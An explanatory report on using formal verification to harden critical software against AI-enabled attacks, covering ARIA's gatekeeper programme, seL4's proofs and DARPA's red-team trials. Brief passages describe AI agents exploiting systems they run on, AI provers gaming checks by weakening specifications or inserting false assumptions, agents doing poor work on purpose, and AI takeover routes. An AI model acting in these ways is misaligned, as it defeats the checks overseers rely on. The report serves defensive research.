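# Formally verified software as a defence of critical infrastructure against unconstrained AI

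## What is being proposed, and what does "formally verified" mean?

Formal verification means using a computer-checked mathematical proof to show that a program does what a precise description of it requires. Specialists have used it for decades on a handful of programs, including an operating-system kernel, a compiler and some encryption software. Several researchers and public funders now want to apply it far more widely, as a defence against dangerous AI. They argue that if the software society depends on provably resists attack, safety depends less on controlling every AI system that might attack it.

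### Protecting the target

These researchers worry about unconstrained AI agents, which are capable, general-purpose AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves and whose behaviour nobody has bounded with enforced restrictions or guarantees. Such an agent may be serving a criminal or a hostile state, perhaps after being stolen, or it may be pursuing its own goals. Misuse has already happened. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's coding assistant in late 2025 to spy on government agencies, banks and chemical manufacturers. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists the possibility that agents acting on their own account will try to exploit flaws in the systems they run on. Whether an agent is misused or acts on its own hardly matters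 if the target is verified, because a proof that no input can break a program holds regardless of who sends the input.

Critical infrastructure is the set of systems whose failure would quickly harm large numbers of people. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) lists power grids, water treatment plants, telecoms, medical records and payment systems, along with the operating systems, browsers and cryptographic libraries they rely on. Intruders are already inside some of these systems. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* reports that the hacking group Volt Typhoon has gained access by exploiting weaknesses in ageing equipment. Hardening a target means changing it so that attacks fail or do little damage, whoever the attacker is. Formal verification is one way to harden software. Disconnecting a machine from the internet is another form of hardening,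 and is much cheaper if the machine doesn't need the connection.

*Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for proposals from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), briefly makes the case for proof. A defender today has to secure every way into a system, while an attacker needs only one chain of flaws that works. ARIA attributes this imbalance to how people currently build software. An attack over a network consists of sending data, and it succeeds when some piece of data drives a program into a state its designers never intended. If the designers can describe all the permitted behaviour and prove that the program stays within it, no such data exists for an attacker to find.

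ARIA limits the claim to what it calls "pure cyber", meaning attacks that work entirely by sending bits to running code. This excludes badly configured systems, tampering with suppliers, physical eavesdropping on a chip, and tricking an employee into giving up a password. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks, so even complete success would not address the causes of most of today's losses.

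### The parts of a verified system

Once somebody has defined exactly what each instruction in a programming language does, any program in that language is a mathematical object. A claim such as "for every input, this program never does X" is then a mathematical statement that is either true or false, and somebody may be able to prove it.

The specification is that sentence, written in a formal language so that it has only one reading. The proof is a chain of steps from the definitions to the specification, each following from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A proof checker is a program that accepts the chain only if every step obeys the rules. The best-known proof checkers are Lean, Rocq and Isabelle. The part of such a tool that does the checking, called the kernel, can be very small. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) puts it at a few thousand lines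 of code, short enough for a person to audit in full.

The trusted computing base is everything outside the proof that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. It is never empty. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) built a set of verified tools meant to require as little trust as possible, but still had to trust the Isabelle kernel, several compilers, the code that reads input files, the code that prints the verdict and the specifications themselves. Philipp also had to trust the hardware and the operating system, because the paper does not consider attacks on them. Verification drastically reduces the amount of code that people have to trust without proof.

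This division of labour lets an untrusted AI write the proof. Finding a proof can take enormous effort, but checking one is mechanical. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) points out that a language model's hallucinations do no harm, because the checker rejects nonsense and the model tries again. They only waste time and computing power. The checker has to be sound, however, and it is software too. In July, Lean's developers repaired a kernel flaw that allowed a maliciously constructed program to get any false theorem accepted (Lean, 2026).

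It is easier for a careless or dishonest AI to change what has to be proved. It can weaken the specification until almost any program satisfies it, or add a false assumption from which every statement follows. Philipp cites a model that learned to do this. To guard against it, Philipp had AI agents write all the code and proofs but barred them from altering a specification once reviewers had approved it. Philipp then tested the safeguards by planting defects. The verified checkers rejected all five forged proofs, but the tools guarding the process let through two of three edits to protected specifications and two of four hidden assumptions before Philipp repaired them. A proof checker also cannot detect mistakes in a specification written in good faith, so *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) calls for people to review and test specifications more carefully than ever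 now that AI writes proofs.

### A worked example

A buffer is a stretch of memory reserved for some purpose, often for holding data that arrives from outside. Suppose it has n cells, with positions 0 to n−1, and a routine writes the value v at position i:

```
write(i, v):
    if i < n then buffer[i] := v
```

Without the test `i < n`, a caller could choose a large `i` and overwrite memory beyond the buffer, which is called a buffer overflow. If that memory holds instructions, or the address of the next instruction, an attacker can replace them and run their own code on the machine.

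The specification requires every write to fall inside the buffer: *for every i from 0 to 2^64−1, if the routine writes to position p, then 0 ≤ p ≤ n−1.* That range covers every possible i, because the routine receives i as a 64-bit number that cannot be negative.

The proof has two cases, which together cover every possible i. If i < n, the routine writes to p = i. Since i is a whole number that is at least 0 and less than n, p lies between 0 and n−1. If i ≥ n, the routine writes nothing, so there is nothing to prove.

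Testing every value of i for a single value of n would mean running the routine 2^64 (about 18 billion billion) times, which would take about 585 years at a billion tests a second. Programmers therefore test a sample of values. Here, testing 0, n−1, n and one very large value would probably be enough.

Testing a sample of inputs becomes less reassuring as soon as the code is slightly harder. Suppose the routine writes k cells in a row, starting at position i, after checking that i + k ≤ n. This check can pass when it shouldn't, because 64-bit addition wraps round to zero at 2^64. With i = 2^64−1 and k = 2, the machine computes i + k = 1, so the check passes and the routine writes far outside the buffer. For k = 2 and a buffer of ordinary size, exactly two of the 2^64 values of i cause the fault, and a tester choosing i at random would almost certainly never hit either. Someone attempting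 the proof finds the problem at once, because "the computed sum is at most n" does not imply "the last position written is at most n−1". The repair is to check that k ≤ n and then that i ≤ n − k. Neither check can wrap, and together they imply that the last position written, i + k − 1, is at most n−1.

Even this small proof depends on the condition that the buffer has n cells. If another part of the program passes the wrong n, the theorem remains true, but the program overwrites the memory anyway. Proving the whole program also requires proving that every caller meets this condition.

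### Grades of "verified"

The proof establishes one part of memory safety, the property that a program never reads or writes memory it should not. This is very useful in practice, since memory-safety bugs account for 70% of all security vulnerabilities, according to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* But the proof does not show that the program does its job, because a routine that ignores its input and never writes anything also satisfies the specification above.

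Full functional correctness is the stronger claim that the program does exactly what it should. For the single-cell routine, this means that if i < n, cell i ends up containing v and every other cell is unchanged, and if i ≥ n, nothing changes. The idle routine fails this. Many published theorems fall between this and the weaker claim. De Moura describes how an AI agent converted zlib, a very widely used compression library, into Lean and proved that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original, for any data under a gigabyte. The theorem is strong in that it covers every permitted input, but a "compressor" that merely copied its input would also satisfy it. It also does not cover what happens when the decompressor receives a corrupt file that no compressor produced, which is what an attacker would send.

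*Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* gives a short argument that a proof of functional correctness can also rule out code injection. Suppose an internet service adds positive numbers and has been proved to output only positive numbers for every possible input. An attacker who could inject code into it could make it output zero. The proof rules that out, so the injection must be impossible. The argument works for any specification that forbids at least one thing the injected code could do, even if it doesn't mention code injection and its author had never heard of the particular attack. The proof must cover the code the machine executes, because a faulty compiler can turn correct source code into a vulnerable program. The argument also rules out only takeovers. A request that crashed the adding service would not violate "outputs only positive numbers", and a crash may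 be all that someone attacking a power station wants.

Memory safety and functional correctness do not guarantee security properties such as isolation. Suppose two customers share the buffer, with the first m cells belonging to one and the rest to the other. The write routine is memory-safe and functionally correct, but it still lets either customer overwrite the other's data. Proving isolation requires a separate theorem that nothing the first customer does can change the second customer's cells. Secrecy requires another theorem, which usually compares two runs of the system. If the runs differ only in the first customer's data, the second customer must see the same thing in both.

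Whoever writes the specification decides what counts as "seeing". De Moura gives the example of an encryption library that gives right answers but whose running time varies slightly with the bits of the secret key. Someone who measures the delays can work out the key. This is a side channel, a leak through physical effects that the program's logic does not describe. A proof of functional correctness does not rule it out, but a proof that the running time never depends on the key would.

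"Verified" means little until one knows which theorem was proved. CompCert, a C compiler, has been proved to translate programs faithfully, including insecure ones. Buterin (2026), in *Vitalik: What is the key to the next phase of Ethereum?*, argues that "provably correct" software is correct only relative to a written statement, but people care about their intention, which no checker can read. Buterin proposes stating the intention several times in different forms, as tests, data types and theorems, and having the computer check that they all agree.

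### Testing, review and patching

Most software relies on methods other than proof for its security. The strongest alternative is fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to make it fail. Donaldson worked mainly on formal methods for twelve years, then switched to fuzzing because it could be applied straight away to projects with millions of lines of code and found bugs that developers confirmed and fixed. But when a fuzzer finds few bugs, it is hard to tell whether the fuzzer is weak or earlier testers had already removed most of them, and no number of clean runs shows that none are left. Fuzzing also needs some way to recognise a failure. Crashes are obvious, but detecting a wrong answer requires some specification of the right one, as proof does.

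Human code review has missed serious flaws for years at a time. Heartbleed, a missing bounds check in the OpenSSL encryption library that exposed the private communications of millions of people, went unnoticed for two years. An AI model recently found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for careful auditing. AI reviewers miss bugs too. Category Labs, a company that develops blockchain software, reported in a post collected in Backlist's *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client* (2026) that leading models often overlooked bugs when reviewing its code but found them when asked to prove the same code correct. The wrap-around error suggests that this is because a reviewer can accept a faulty line that looks plausible, while a proof that the code is correct can't be completed until the fault is fixed.

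The usual response to a known flaw is a patch. Ammann, who directs the ARIA programme, supports using AI to find and fix as many bugs as possible, but calls the process a cat-and-mouse game. Better bug-finding tools help attackers and defenders about equally, and defenders must then install the repair on old machines that may have to stay running. Attackers can exploit the flaw during the patch gap, the time between its discovery and the installation of the repair. Each patch also fixes only one flaw, whereas a proof of memory safety rules out a whole class of flaws in the code it covers.

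Proofs take a lot of work, which has been the main reason to rely on the alternatives. For seL4, the verified operating-system kernel, Kleppmann counts 23 lines of proof for every line of code. People who verify software have therefore tended to choose a narrow property or a small program. Donaldson's verification tool, for example, was meant to prove only that parallel programs on graphics chips were free of one kind of memory conflict. Buterin would concentrate the effort on a small secure core, such as an operating-system kernel. He would run everything else in sandboxes, with only the permissions each program needs, so that a bug in unverified code does limited damage.

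## Why harden the targets instead of restricting the AI agents?

Governments can restrict AI agents by licensing developers, requiring safety tests or controlling who buys powerful chips, and developers can train models to refuse harmful requests. These are more obvious responses to a dangerous agent than proving software secure, which takes a lot of work. Most advocates of hardening want some of these restrictions too, but they argue that restrictions fail if even a few people escape them, and that capable models eventually reach those people. They also argue that a hardened target resists every attacker, including those nobody has identified.

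### Restrictions leak

A restriction on dangerous agents works only if nearly everyone who could run one obeys it. Suppose a hundred organisations could each build such an agent, and each has a 99% chance of keeping it contained. If their failures are independent, the chance that all hundred keep their agents contained is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

Safety rules would probably exempt some of those organisations from the start. Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues in *d/acc* that militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and that a government's safety rules would by default exempt its own military and the companies that work closely with it. He also thinks that rules become outdated. SB-1047, a 2024 California bill, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, then trained a model of comparable quality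 for $6 million, and in newer models the expense was shifting from training to use.

Capable models also spread. Buterin's rule of thumb is that whatever a supercomputer can do today, a laptop will probably be able to do in five years. If that is right, a limit on large computers only delays the problem, so he treats restrictions as a way to gain time for something more durable. Developers speed up the spread when they publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and nobody can recall the copies.

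Hardening doesn't need everyone's consent. A water company that secures its controllers gets the protection whether or not other companies, or other countries, do the same. Buterin illustrates this with an imaginary pandemic in 2042, in which air filters have already cut transmission so far that the outbreak dies away even though only 60% of people wear masks and stay at home after a positive test.

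Attackers can still move on to unhardened targets, so partial hardening protects only some people. A restriction that only some obey also helps, because it reduces the number of attackers. Having fewer attackers helps a lot against ordinary crime, but much less when a single agent could cause a catastrophe.

### What no agent can do

Hardened targets would have to withstand agents more capable than any that exist today. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) gives the main reason to think they could, which is that no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible, such as finding an input that breaks a program when none exists.

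Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, thought the usual work on alignment was valuable but inadequate. Alignment training adjusts a model to follow human preferences, but it offers little protection when malicious people can obtain open-source models. An AI's computations harm people only when they lead to actions in the world, so Tegmark and Omohundro wanted safety built into the systems through which an AI would act. Their first priorities were nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, followed by the chips that run AI and the factories that make them. Existing protection has sometimes been dismal. For example, they report that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000.

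Tegmark and Omohundro also explain why the target may be easier to verify than the agent. The inner workings of language models look far too messy for proof, so they expect that most verified programs of the future won't be neural networks. AI would discover useful methods and then rewrite them as ordinary code with proofs attached. A target such as a login system is already ordinary code. They call it quite easy to specify that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials, although a thief using a stolen password would not violate that specification.

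Much of the plan nevertheless restricts AI agents. It would require every maker of sufficiently powerful hardware to build machines that run a program only if it comes with a proof that it meets agreed safety standards. Older chips, and chips from a country that ignored the rule, would still run any program. This part of the plan therefore needs near-universal compliance, as a licensing law does, but verifying the systems that an agent would attack does not.

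### Defensive acceleration

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) argued that the direction of technological progress matters as well as its speed, because some inventions reduce the harm that others do. He proposed a general strategy of favouring defence, called d/acc, where "d" stands for defensive, decentralised and differential, and "acc" for acceleration. Its followers try to speed up technologies that make defence easier relative to attack, and prefer those that don't give a central authority more power.

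Buterin has political reasons for not simply wanting a strong authority to police AI. When attack is easy, people need a protector, and the protector may stay in charge permanently. The authority can also cause the disaster. Buterin cites governments' funding of research that may have started the Covid pandemic, and the years the World Health Organization took to acknowledge that the disease was airborne. If defence is easy, people can stay safe without trusting that good people, or good AIs, are in charge.

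Buterin also asked followers on three platforms whether they would rather see a very dangerous technology monopolised or delayed by ten years. They overwhelmingly chose delay on every platform and for each of three possible monopolists. The poll shows how little those followers trust a monopoly, but it is weak support for d/acc because a ten-year delay is itself a restriction. Buterin opposes general delay because technology has brought enormous benefits, such as longer lives, and because whoever cheats on an agreement to slow down gets ahead.

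According to Buterin, an AI could take over the world by hacking computers, creating a plague or manipulating people, and each threat needs its own defences. Formal verification, like sandboxing and secure hardware, mainly defends against hacking, so even perfect software would do little to stop plagues or manipulation. To get the defences built, Buterin suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI hijacks it to do catastrophic harm, which would give every owner of a vulnerable system a financial reason to secure it.

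### The gatekeeper

David Dalrymple (davidad) started from the different problem of how to use very powerful AI without losing control of it. In December 2022, Dalrymple proposed in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* that such an AI should act on the world only once there is a proof about what it would do there.

People and AI tools would first write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, in a form people could understand. Representatives of those affected would state, in the same mathematical language, which outcomes they wanted and which were unacceptable. Developers would then train an AI inside the model, and a checker would try to prove that the AI's chance of causing an unacceptable outcome stayed below a limit. Finally, the representatives would decide whether to deploy it. Since nobody knows the world exactly, the model would contain ranges of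 probabilities. If the evidence put the chance of a transformer failing on a hot day between 1% and 3%, the proof would have to hold for every value in that range.

This became the basis of Safeguarded AI, the programme that davidad designed for ARIA. In its original 2024 thesis, ARIA called the checking system a gatekeeper. A specification for an AI that runs a power grid, for example, might limit the probability of injuring anyone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. If the AI failed a check, a backup controller with stronger guarantees but poorer performance would take over.

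A gatekeeper protects people from the agent behind it, but not from an agent that somebody else runs without one. ARIA therefore hoped to persuade the world's AI powers to use advanced AI only through gatekeepers. It thought they might agree if the restricted period lasted less than 15 years and AI with guarantees earned more than 5% of what unconstrained AI could earn in that time. By the end of the period, AI with guarantees would have built defences strong enough to make rogue AIs an acceptable risk.

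These numbers come from a simple game between two players, each of whom chooses the safe route or the ordinary one. Let T be the length of the restricted period in years and a the share of ordinary AI's profits that safe AI earns during it. Let d be the value today of a pound received in a year's time, which ARIA set at 1/1.0533 using an American interest rate. The share of the total value that the safe route preserves is then:

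```
V = d^T + (1 − d^T) × a
```

The first term is the value of everything after year T, when the restriction ends. The second is the reduced income before then. ARIA hoped that a successful programme would make 10 years and 16.9% realistic, which gives V ≈ 66%. It took the prevailing view to be 30 years and 3%, which gives only about 23%, so both players would rather race. The two conditions, 15 years and 5%, give about 49%. ARIA assumed even odds of an accident with ordinary AI because it had no better information. At those odds, keeping half the value safely is worth about as much as gambling for all of it.

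Meeting the conditions would turn the game into a stag hunt, in which cooperation is each player's best choice so long as the other cooperates too. The players would still have to trust each other and agree that ordinary AI is very dangerous. ARIA's own sensitivity analysis shows that if an accident is unlikely enough, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by racing whatever the other does. A good demonstration of gatekeepers might not persuade a government that already saw little danger.

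### ARIA changes course

ARIA divided the £59 million programme into three parts. The first would build tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. The second would adapt leading AI models to use those tools, and the third would apply the results to problems such as balancing energy networks and running clinical trials. For the second part, on machine learning, ARIA first paid a handful of teams to spend three and a half months developing proposals. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* then offered £18 million to one organisation, with a deadline of 1 October 2025.

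ARIA never awarded the grant. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, a November 2025 interview, davidad explained that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, and that even without ARIA's help, general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the abilities the grant was supposed to produce. Shortly before the deadline, davidad told two colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not choose none of the applicants. One of them, the chief technology officer, suggested stopping immediately, and the chief executive agreed.

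As a first demonstration of the tools, davidad now favoured a formally verified firewall to protect connections between sites over the open internet. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once used dedicated wires for these connections, and the move to the internet made the systems easier to attack. DARPA's HACMS programme had shown that formal verification could make software meaningfully secure, and davidad hoped that AI would make verification faster and cheaper. An operator could install such a firewall without waiting for an international agreement.

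According to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026), davidad had handed the programme to Nora Ammann and moved to an advisory role by the end of April 2026. In May ARIA published a new thesis that gave a second reason for the change. ARIA now thought that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely, and it would concentrate on making society more resilient instead. ARIA offered no evidence for this, and davidad had not mentioned it in the interview, where he attributed the change to the speed of AI progress. The two reasons are related, because faster progress leaves less time to negotiate. The original plan had allowed up to 15 years.

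ARIA moved the £18 million to the work on tools. It kept the applications part but made cybersecurity that part's initial focus, and later opened the £20 million call for verified software. The work on tools still has four strands: mathematical theory, software infrastructure, ways for people to direct and check AI's work, and who should decide what the specifications require. ARIA also still wants to verify controllers for physical systems, with monitors and backups, so it has kept much of the gatekeeper's engineering. Resilience against rogue AIs was one eventual use of gatekeepers in the 2024 plan, but under the 2026 plan it no longer depends on countries first agreeing to use them.

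The new plan still relies on AI agents to write most of the proofs. A proof checker would reject bad proofs, but an uncooperative agent could do poor work or none. ARIA lists as an open question whether leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

### Patching and the Y2K comparison

Ammann argued for the new course in a public letter in June 2026, *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. It begins with a talk by Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Anthropic, on how AI models had found thousands of software flaws, including one that had been in the Linux kernel since 2003. The method combined a little expert guidance with a short script that prompted a model to read each file, find something exploitable and check that the attack worked. Attackers with far less expertise could soon do something similar, running many copies at once.

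Defenders can use the same method, and every repair makes it harder to chain several flaws into a serious attack. But the method helps both sides about equally, so attackers can still find flaws that defenders miss. As a rough example, suppose a system has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find 90 of them independently. On average, attackers will know of nine that defenders have missed (100 × 0.9 × 0.1). If both sides improve until they find 99, attackers will still know of about one.

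Two sides using the same model would find many of the same flaws, so attackers would have fewer that only they knew about. But attackers could still exploit a shared discovery before operators patched it, and Ammann points to a standing backlog of repairs. Where a proof has removed a whole class of flaws, it no longer matters who searches faster. Buterin drew a similar conclusion that May. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Buterin Predicts AI-Secured Blockchain Future* reports that he rejected the view that AI bug-finding would make secure code impossible, largely because AI can also help write proofs.

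Ammann compares the work ahead to the Y2K problem. Many old programs stored only the last two digits of the year and could have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Thousands of teams repaired them in advance, and people now remember Y2K as a disaster that never happened. For a similar effort against AI-enabled attacks, Ammann suggests starting with components that many others depend on, such as operating systems, browsers, compilers and proof checkers. Other candidates are the software used to train and run AI, and verified devices that operators can add at the edge of a network without replacing the old equipment behind them.

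Ammann concedes that specifying real systems correctly remains hard and that, unlike with Y2K, nobody knows the deadline. The Y2K teams also knew which mistake to look for, and no attacker was searching for the instances they missed.

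## What does a proof about an operating system guarantee, and did it stop real attackers?

Ammann's list of software to verify first includes operating systems, because every other program on a machine depends on them. An attacker who controls the kernel, the part of an operating system with unrestricted access to the hardware, controls everything else on the machine too. Mainstream operating systems contain tens of millions of lines of code. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, applies the rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines and concludes that they have thousands of faults.

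A microkernel is a much smaller kernel that does little beyond isolating programs from each other and controlling how they communicate. File systems, network software and device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. Gernot Heiser's group in Sydney wrote a microkernel called seL4 in about 10,000 lines of C. On 29 July 2009 the group finished the first machine-checked proof that an operating-system kernel's code meets its specification. DARPA, the American military's research agency, later hired professional hackers to attack aircraft that ran seL4.

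### Permissions that programs cannot forge

A program on seL4 can affect an object outside itself only if it holds a capability for that object. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, a 2018 article by seL4's developers, defines a capability as a reference to an object together with a set of rights over it. The objects include stretches of memory, threads (running programs) and endpoints, through which programs exchange messages. If one program may only send through an endpoint and another may only receive from it, messages can pass through that endpoint only from the first program to the second.

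Programs can't forge capabilities, because only the kernel can write to the memory that holds them. A program refers to a capability by its slot number, for example by asking the kernel to send a message using the capability in slot 5. The kernel then checks the rights in that slot. A made-up slot number leads either to an empty slot or to a capability the program already has. Holders can pass on copies with the same rights or fewer, and can revoke them later.

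Most operating systems instead keep a list, for each object, of who may use it. Heiser points out that this exposes them to an attack called the confused deputy. Suppose an intruder can't alter the password file, but can ask a privileged printing service to write its log to any file the intruder names. If the intruder names the password file, the service overwrites it using its own rights. On seL4, the request would have to include a capability for the password file, which the intruder doesn't have.

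### From the specification to the machine code

The abstract specification describes what each request does to the state of the machine, but not how. For example, if the sender of a message holds the right capability and a thread is waiting at the endpoint, the message moves into that thread's buffer and the thread becomes ready to run. The C code does this with pointers, linked lists and packed bits.

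The main theorem is that the C code *refines* the specification, which means that every behaviour of the code is one the specification allows. If B(X) is the set of possible behaviours of X, then:

```
B(C code) ⊆ B(specification)
```

To prove this, one first defines when a state c of the real memory represents a state a of the specification, written c ~ a. One then shows that the following holds for every request:

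```
if c ~ a and the code can go from c to c',
then the specification can go from a to some a' with c' ~ a'
```

If the machine starts in a state that matches the specification and every step preserves the match, the code always follows the specification. The proof must also show that the code never does anything whose effect the C language leaves undefined, which rules out buffer overflows and many other common errors.

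These steps work only if the kernel's data are consistent. For example, every capability must refer to an object that still exists. The team therefore had to prove that every operation preserves all such conditions. In *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification*, Heiser says this took a large part of the effort, because almost everything in a microkernel affects everything else.

*seL4: Formal Verification of an Operating-System Kernel* proves properties of the kernel's C code and assumes that the compiler translates it correctly. That was a big assumption. The seL4 team uses GCC, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and the definition of C is ambiguous enough for a compiler to interpret a line differently from the proof. The team later built tools that take the compiled binary and prove that it behaves as the C proof assumes. The compiler no longer has to be correct, because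 a binary that behaves differently won't pass this check.

### The security theorems

Functional correctness does not guarantee isolation, so the researchers proved further theorems about the specification. These theorems also apply to the code because the code refines the specification.

The theorems refer to a policy, which lists what each program may do to each of the others. Programs can pass capabilities around, so the researchers first proved that no program ever gains more authority than the policy gives it. The integrity theorem then states that a program can change only what its permissions let it change:

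```
if program A acts and the machine goes from state s to s',
then s'(x) = s(x) for every location x that the policy does not let A change
```

This includes changes that the kernel makes at A's request. If A's only right over B is to send it messages, A can change B's message buffer and wake B up, but cannot change the rest of B's memory.

The confidentiality theorem compares two runs of the machine. Write s ≈ t for a program if it has the same data in states s and t. In simplified form:

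```
if s ≈ t for B and for every program that may pass information to B,
and both runs take one step, to s' and t',
then s' ≈ t' for B
```

If the two runs differ only in a secret that nobody may pass to B, B never sees a difference. This theorem needs stricter conditions than the integrity theorem. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, it applies only between groups of programs that the kernel schedules as separate security domains, not between arbitrary threads.

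The protection that both theorems offer depends on the policy an engineer writes. If the policy mistakenly lets the camera software read an encryption key, the theorems still hold, but they don't protect the key from that software. Such mistakes are easy to make when writing permissions by hand, because even a drone's computer can contain tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities. The developers therefore wrote a tool called CAmkES, which takes a description of the components and their permitted connections, generates the detailed permissions and proves that they match the description.

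### Where the proofs stop

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what must be true for the theorems to apply to a real machine. About 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors and about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel must be correct. The hardware must work as its manual describes, including the caches, which keep copies of recently used data close to the processor. Heiser mentions Rowhammer, an attack that corrupts memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells, as one way hardware can break this assumption.

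Direct memory access is a more common problem. Network cards and disks often read and write memory without going through the processor, so a malicious or badly programmed device could overwrite the kernel. Many machines have an IOMMU, which limits the memory each device can reach, but the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* notes that none of the proofs cover it. The confidentiality theorem also doesn't cover timing side channels.

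The seL4 Foundation reports that nobody has found a violation of the functional-correctness theorem in verified code since 2009. It has found small defects in every class of unverified code, including unverified code in kernel versions that count as verified. Its *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a serious flaw that let a program with enough permissions crash the machine. The program could keep an out-of-date capability for memory no longer in use, then ask the kernel to tidy the cache for that memory, which made the kernel try to use a missing address. Every earlier version had this flaw, including verified ones for 32-bit Arm chips. The proofs did not rule it out because they assume that cache operations work. Another flaw let an attacker run code inside the kernel, but only in an unverified version for Intel-type processors.

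The next release fixed more flaws, including a number that Anthropic had reported. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, these flaws were in unverified versions or in code that the proofs leave out. That is encouraging for the proofs, but an attacker could still exploit flaws the proofs don't cover.

The strength of the guarantee also depends on the processor. In 2026 the coverage for a single core was as follows:

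| Processor family | C code matches specification | Integrity | Confidentiality | Compiled binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 64-bit Arm | yes | yes | yes | not listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 64-bit Intel and AMD | yes | no | no | no |

The board in the 32-bit Arm row has the most proofs. RISC-V International's *seL4 Integrity Enforcement Proved for RISC-V* reports the binary result for RISC-V, an open processor design. In 2026 the company Proofcraft also proved the C code correct on RISC-V for a version of seL4 that guarantees processor time to urgent tasks, which matters for cars and aircraft. The equivalent proof for 64-bit Arm was still in progress.

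None of these proofs covers a kernel running on several cores at once, although most modern processors have more than one. Lewis (2024) writes in *seL4 Multikernel Roadmap and Concurrency Verification* that seL4 is the world's most highly assured kernel "only when running on a single core". With two cores, one can change the kernel's data while the other is halfway through reading it, so a proof about one uninterrupted sequence of steps no longer applies. Engineers are working on a verified multikernel, which runs a separate copy of the kernel on each core. At the seL4 Summit (2026), Riverside Research presented an alternative with one kernel for all the cores, but only as a proof of concept. For now, owners have to leave the other cores idle or give up the full guarantee by running unverified code.

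### What the proof cost

The original proof covered about 8,500 lines of C and used a 4,900-line specification. The proof was 200,000 lines long, of which people wrote 165,000 and tools generated the rest. It has since grown to well over a million lines as researchers have added theorems and extended it to more processors.

Published figures for the labour differ mainly because they count different work. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) gives two person-years for designing and writing the kernel, 11 for proving it correct and nine for developing the proof tools. The usual figure of about 20 combines the proof and the tools. Heiser prefers 11, because other projects can reuse the tools. Including the design and writing gives 22. Some accounts give about 27, which must include further work, probably the later proofs about security and the binary.

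Heiser also objects to comparing projects by lines of proof per line of code, because a stronger theorem about the same code needs a longer proof. Research he cites suggests that proof length grows roughly with the square of the length of the statement proved. seL4's specification is 2.9 times as long as that of SeKVM, another verified system, so this rule predicts a proof 8.3 times as long. The actual proof is 6.9 times as long. The rule fits much less well for CertiKOS, a third system, which needed 95,000 lines of proof for a specification of only 1,400 lines.

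If the rule is roughly right, it pays to divide software into parts. For a specification of length S, split into k independent parts of equal length, the cost is proportional to:

```
k × (S/k)² = S²/k
```

Verifying ten parts would then take a tenth as much work as verifying one large program. The saving would be smaller for real parts, because they overlap and somebody has to prove that they work together. Heiser thinks that seL4 can't be divided like this, but it can keep the programs that run on it separate enough to verify one at a time. AI is also reducing the work, as Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports for 123 software libraries.

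### DARPA's trials

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme, HACMS, tested whether formal methods could protect real vehicles. Its two aircraft were a small quadcopter built from open-source parts and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. A red team of professional hackers had full knowledge of each system, including its source code. DARPA excluded physical access and assumed that the hardware was correct, because it was mainly worried about remote attacks that could hit many vehicles at once.

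The red team first had six weeks to attack the original vehicles, and found serious flaws in all of them. While the quadcopter was flying, the team connected to it, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the flight. Boeing's engineers believed the Little Bird was immune, according to DARPA, but the red team quickly got into its computers and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere.

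The defenders then rebuilt the quadcopter over 16 months. They replaced the processor and added a small real-time operating system called eChronos. They rewrote much of the flight and communications software in Ivory, a programming language designed to prevent memory errors. About 80,000 of the 100,000 lines were new. The team proved that the software was memory-safe, that it discarded any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials, and that it eventually acted on any valid command it received. The red team had another six weeks and failed to break in by radio. This first success can't be credited to the verified kernel, seL4, because the quadcopter didn't run it yet.

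In the second phase, the researchers added seL4 and deliberately kept an unverified Linux system with a camera application. This made the problem more realistic, because few owners can replace all the software on a vehicle. Both aircraft now had one computer for flying and another for communications and the mission. The mission computer ran seL4, which isolated Linux from the security-critical programs.

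The hackers again failed to break in remotely. DARPA then gave them administrator access inside Linux to simulate a successful break-in. Over six weeks they could not get out of Linux or disrupt the flight of either aircraft. In one test they attacked from inside the quadcopter while it was flying. The attack "totally destroyed" the camera application, according to Fisher and colleagues, but the quadcopter kept flying normally.

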